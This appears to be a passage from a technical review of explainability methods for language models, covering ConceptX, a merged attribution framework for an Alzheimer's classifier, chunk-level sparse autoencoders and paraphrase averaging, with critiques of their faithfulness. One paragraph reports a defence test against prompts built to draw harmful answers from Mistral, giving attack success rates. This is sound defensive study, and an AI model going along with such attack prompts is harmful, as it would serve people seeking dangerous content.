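Replacing a word leaves no gap in the sentence. *Concept-Level Explainability for Auditing & Steering LLM Responses* (Amara, Sevastjanova and El-Assady, 2025) uses this idea in ConceptX, which explains a language model's whole response to a prompt. In this paper, a "concept" is a content word in the prompt, such as a noun or a verb, not a direction inside the model.

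ConceptX measures the cosine similarity between the response and a target text. The target can be the model's original response, a reference text or a single word such as "woman". It then estimates each content word's average effect on that similarity over many combinations of content words. When a combination leaves a word out, ConceptX can delete it, replace it with a neutral word chosen by GPT-4o mini, or replace it with its opposite.

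In one test, Amara and colleagues removed the highest-scored word from film review sentences and recorded how much the predicted sentiment changed. A larger change is better. In another, they removed the highest-scored word from prompts designed to draw harmful answers from Mistral and counted how many attacks still worked. Without any defence, 46.3% of attacks worked. The table includes TokenSHAP, an earlier method that deletes tokens and scores function words too.

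| How the method found the word | Sentiment change, Gemma | Sentiment change, Mistral | Attacks that still worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.132 | 0.133 | 38.3% |
| TokenSHAP | 0.333 | 0.236 | 31.2% |
| ConceptX, deletion | 0.281 | 0.247 | 24.2% |
| ConceptX, neutral word | 0.252 | 0.253 | 28.1% |
| ConceptX, opposite | 0.297 | 0.232 | not reported |

Neutral replacement beat deletion in only one of the three comparisons, by 0.006. If broken sentences were the main problem with deletion, we would expect replacement to have a clearer advantage.

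The sentiment test is also a weak check on faithfulness, because a separate RoBERTa classifier measured the change. The test shows whether the chosen word carries sentiment, but not whether Gemma or Mistral relied on it. GPT-4o mini did best, with 0.417 for both models, when the researchers asked it to name the most emotional word. A different test measured how closely the model's response to only the highest-scored words resembled its original response. ConceptX matched or beat TokenSHAP on that test, which is better evidence of faithfulness, but for the method as a whole and not for the effect of replacement.

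Amara and colleagues also wrote 240 prompts such as "You are a woman. Describe an ideal CEO." ConceptX ranked the gender word first or second in over half of them, while TokenSHAP did so in fewer than 10%. Part of this gap arises because ConceptX ranks only the content words and TokenSHAP ranks every word. In this example, a random ranking of the four or so content words would put "woman" in the top two about half the time, compared with a quarter of the time for a random ranking of all eight words.

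Scoring only content words can make maps steadier for the wrong reason. In "The plot is not interesting", ConceptX keeps "not" in place and doesn't score it, so it can only attribute the complaint to other words. Amara and colleagues suggest that TokenSHAP did better on Gemma because that model depends more on words like "not" and "without".

In a concept map, what a word's score means also depends on the word that replaces it. Suppose the "weak plot" score of a review is 0.6 with "dragged", 0.1 with "continued", 0.2 with "ended" and −0.3 with "raced". "Dragged" then scores 0.5, 0.4 or 0.9, depending on the substitute. If a language model substitutes "continued" in one paraphrase and "ended" in another, the maps will differ for that reason alone. Using the same substitute in both versions avoids this, as long as it fits both sentences.

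### Merging six methods into one map

Different attribution methods often mark different words in the same text. In *A Monosemantic Attribution Framework for Stable Interpretability*, Mamalakis, Azevedo and colleagues (2026) combine six of these methods to explain the predictions of ModernBERT, a newer relative of BERT, which they trained to recognise Alzheimer's disease from text generated from clinical data.

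They first take a weighted average of the six maps:

φ̄ = w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + w₆φ₆

A second network, the explanation optimiser, then learns to produce one map for each text. It is trained to make the map similar to the average, stable, and sparse, meaning that a few tokens receive most of the score. In some versions, the framework calculates the importance of SAE features and then traces it back to the tokens.

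The main stability measure compares the change in the map with the change in the input, so a lower number means a steadier map. These are the results for patients with Alzheimer's disease:

| Version | Instability | Sparseness |
|---|---|---|
| One gradient method | 5.61 | 0.33 |
| The same method with an SAE | 5.63 | 0.20 |
| Optimiser | 5.05 | 0.42 |
| Optimiser with an SAE | 1.62 | 0.27 |
| Optimiser with an SAE and a shared pattern | 5.44 | 0.40 |

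Adding an SAE hardly changed the stability of the gradient method in the table. Mamalakis and colleagues report large gains in stability for layer conductance, another of the six methods, and especially for the optimiser, which they had trained to be stable.

This measure tracks how a map responds to changes in the input. The framework was meant to resolve disagreement between methods, which this measure doesn't capture. Readers no longer see that disagreement because they get one map instead of six, but the six methods may still disagree as much as before.

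Whether the merged map is better depends on why the methods disagree. If one method gives "plot" 0.8 and "dragged" 0.2, and another gives the reverse, the average is 0.5 for each word. That average is probably closer to the truth than a typical single map if the difference comes from random errors. But if one method is right and the other is wrong, the average is less accurate than the right method's map. The six methods' errors also aren't independent, since four of the methods use gradients. A fifth, layer activation, does not use the prediction that the map is supposed to explain.

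The shared pattern in the last row does act on variation between inputs, because a constraint during training pushes the maps of different patients towards a common structure. If the classifier relies on a memory test for some patients and on a questionnaire about daily activities for others, the constraint could hide that real difference. By the measure in the table, it also removed all the stability that the optimiser had gained from the SAE.

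The maps could also be stable when the classifier was inaccurate. On a second set of patients from Latin America, the optimiser with an SAE had an instability of only 0.68 for those with Alzheimer's, although ModernBERT was just 55% accurate on that data without further training. The main results include no deletion or insertion test. Instead, Mamalakis and colleagues gave the highest-scored half of the tokens to ChatGPT-5.1, which found more clinically meaningful patterns in the versions with an SAE. This is evidence that the maps are plausible, but it doesn't show that the classifier used those tokens.

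### Learning concepts from longer passages

An SAE feature that depends on one word will miss texts that express the same idea differently. In *Beyond Token Scale*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) try to prevent this by training SAEs on chunks of 32 to 512 tokens. They average a chunk's internal vectors and give the SAE only the average. One design is trained to reconstruct that average, and another to predict the average of a neighbouring chunk that the language model read separately. Wording found in only one chunk helps little with this prediction, so the second design's features should favour what the two chunks have in common.

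The researchers trained these SAEs on Qwen3.5-9B-Base, along with two token-level SAEs for comparison. They then looked for features that respond to kinds of reasoning, such as backtracking, where a writer gives up one plan and tries another.

Wang and colleagues tested features on passages rewritten to keep the reasoning but drop cue words such as "wait". The backtracking feature from the design that rebuilds the average still detected 66% of these passages, while the features of the two token-level SAEs detected fewer than 5%. This is closer to a paraphrase test for concepts than the other studies in this section, although it measures whether the feature responds, not which words the response is attributed to.

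Backtracking was one of five kinds of reasoning, and the gap across all five was smaller. A combined score also counted how often a feature correctly ignored passages with the cue words but not the reasoning. A standard token-level SAE scored 46.6%, and three versions of a design that combines both training tasks scored 59% to 64%. One of the token-level SAEs was still the best at detecting reasoning in the original passages.

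The gain goes beyond smoothing. A feature that responded to everything would detect all the rewritten passages, but it would also wrongly respond to the ones with only cue words. In a random sample of 1,000 features from each SAE, a language model judged that 34.8% of the chunk-level features stood for a stable idea that no surface pattern could explain, compared with 17.2% of the features from the standard token-level SAE.

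In return, the analyst loses the concept's location within the chunk, because each feature has only one activation per chunk. Since the chunk's vector is an average, an active feature's activation can be split exactly into a contribution from each position plus a constant, but finding the input words behind it still requires a back-projection.

Averaging also makes short remarks hard to detect. A token that would score 8 on its own, among others that would score 0, raises the activation by 0.25 in a chunk of 32 tokens but by only 0.016 in a chunk of 512. Goldberg and colleagues found that a text's strongest token usually revealed a concept better than its averaged vector did. Their concept vectors did not come from chunk-level SAEs, but the result suggests that chunks are better for detecting ideas that run through a passage than a brief complaint in a long review. An eight-word review is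 far shorter than the smallest chunk.

### Averaging over paraphrases

A further proposal is to map several paraphrases of a text and average the results. The analyst writes m versions, checks that they have the same meaning and similar concept scores, and maps each with the same concept vector and method. After matching the words across versions, the average share of word j is

ā_j = (a_1j + a_2j + … + a_mj) / m

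where a_ij is the word's share in version i. This could reduce the effects of sentence structure and of deletions that damage one version more than another. If the share of "dragged" typically varies by 0.15 between versions, averaging nine of them would bring the typical error down to about 0.05. That assumes independent variation. Paraphrases from one language model are likely to reuse the same few constructions, so the real gain would probably be smaller.

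The number of model runs grows with the number of versions. Occlusion takes 11 runs for a ten-token sentence, and 220 runs for 20 versions of similar length. For a 200-token review, 20 versions would take 4,020 runs, and someone would also have to write and check the versions. Some words will also have no counterpart in other versions. "The story never gets going" has no single word that matches "dragged", so the analyst would have to match whole phrases and lose some detail.

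The average may also be less faithful to the text being explained. Suppose removing "dragged" lowers the concept score by 0.2 in the original review and by 0.6 on average across the paraphrases. The correct value for that review is 0.2, while the average describes the word's usual effect when someone makes this complaint. It would be safer to keep the original map and print each word's range across the paraphrases next to it. A range of 0.15 to 0.25 would suggest that the score hardly depends on the phrasing, while a range of 0 to 0.9 would show that it shouldn't be applied to other versions of the sentence.
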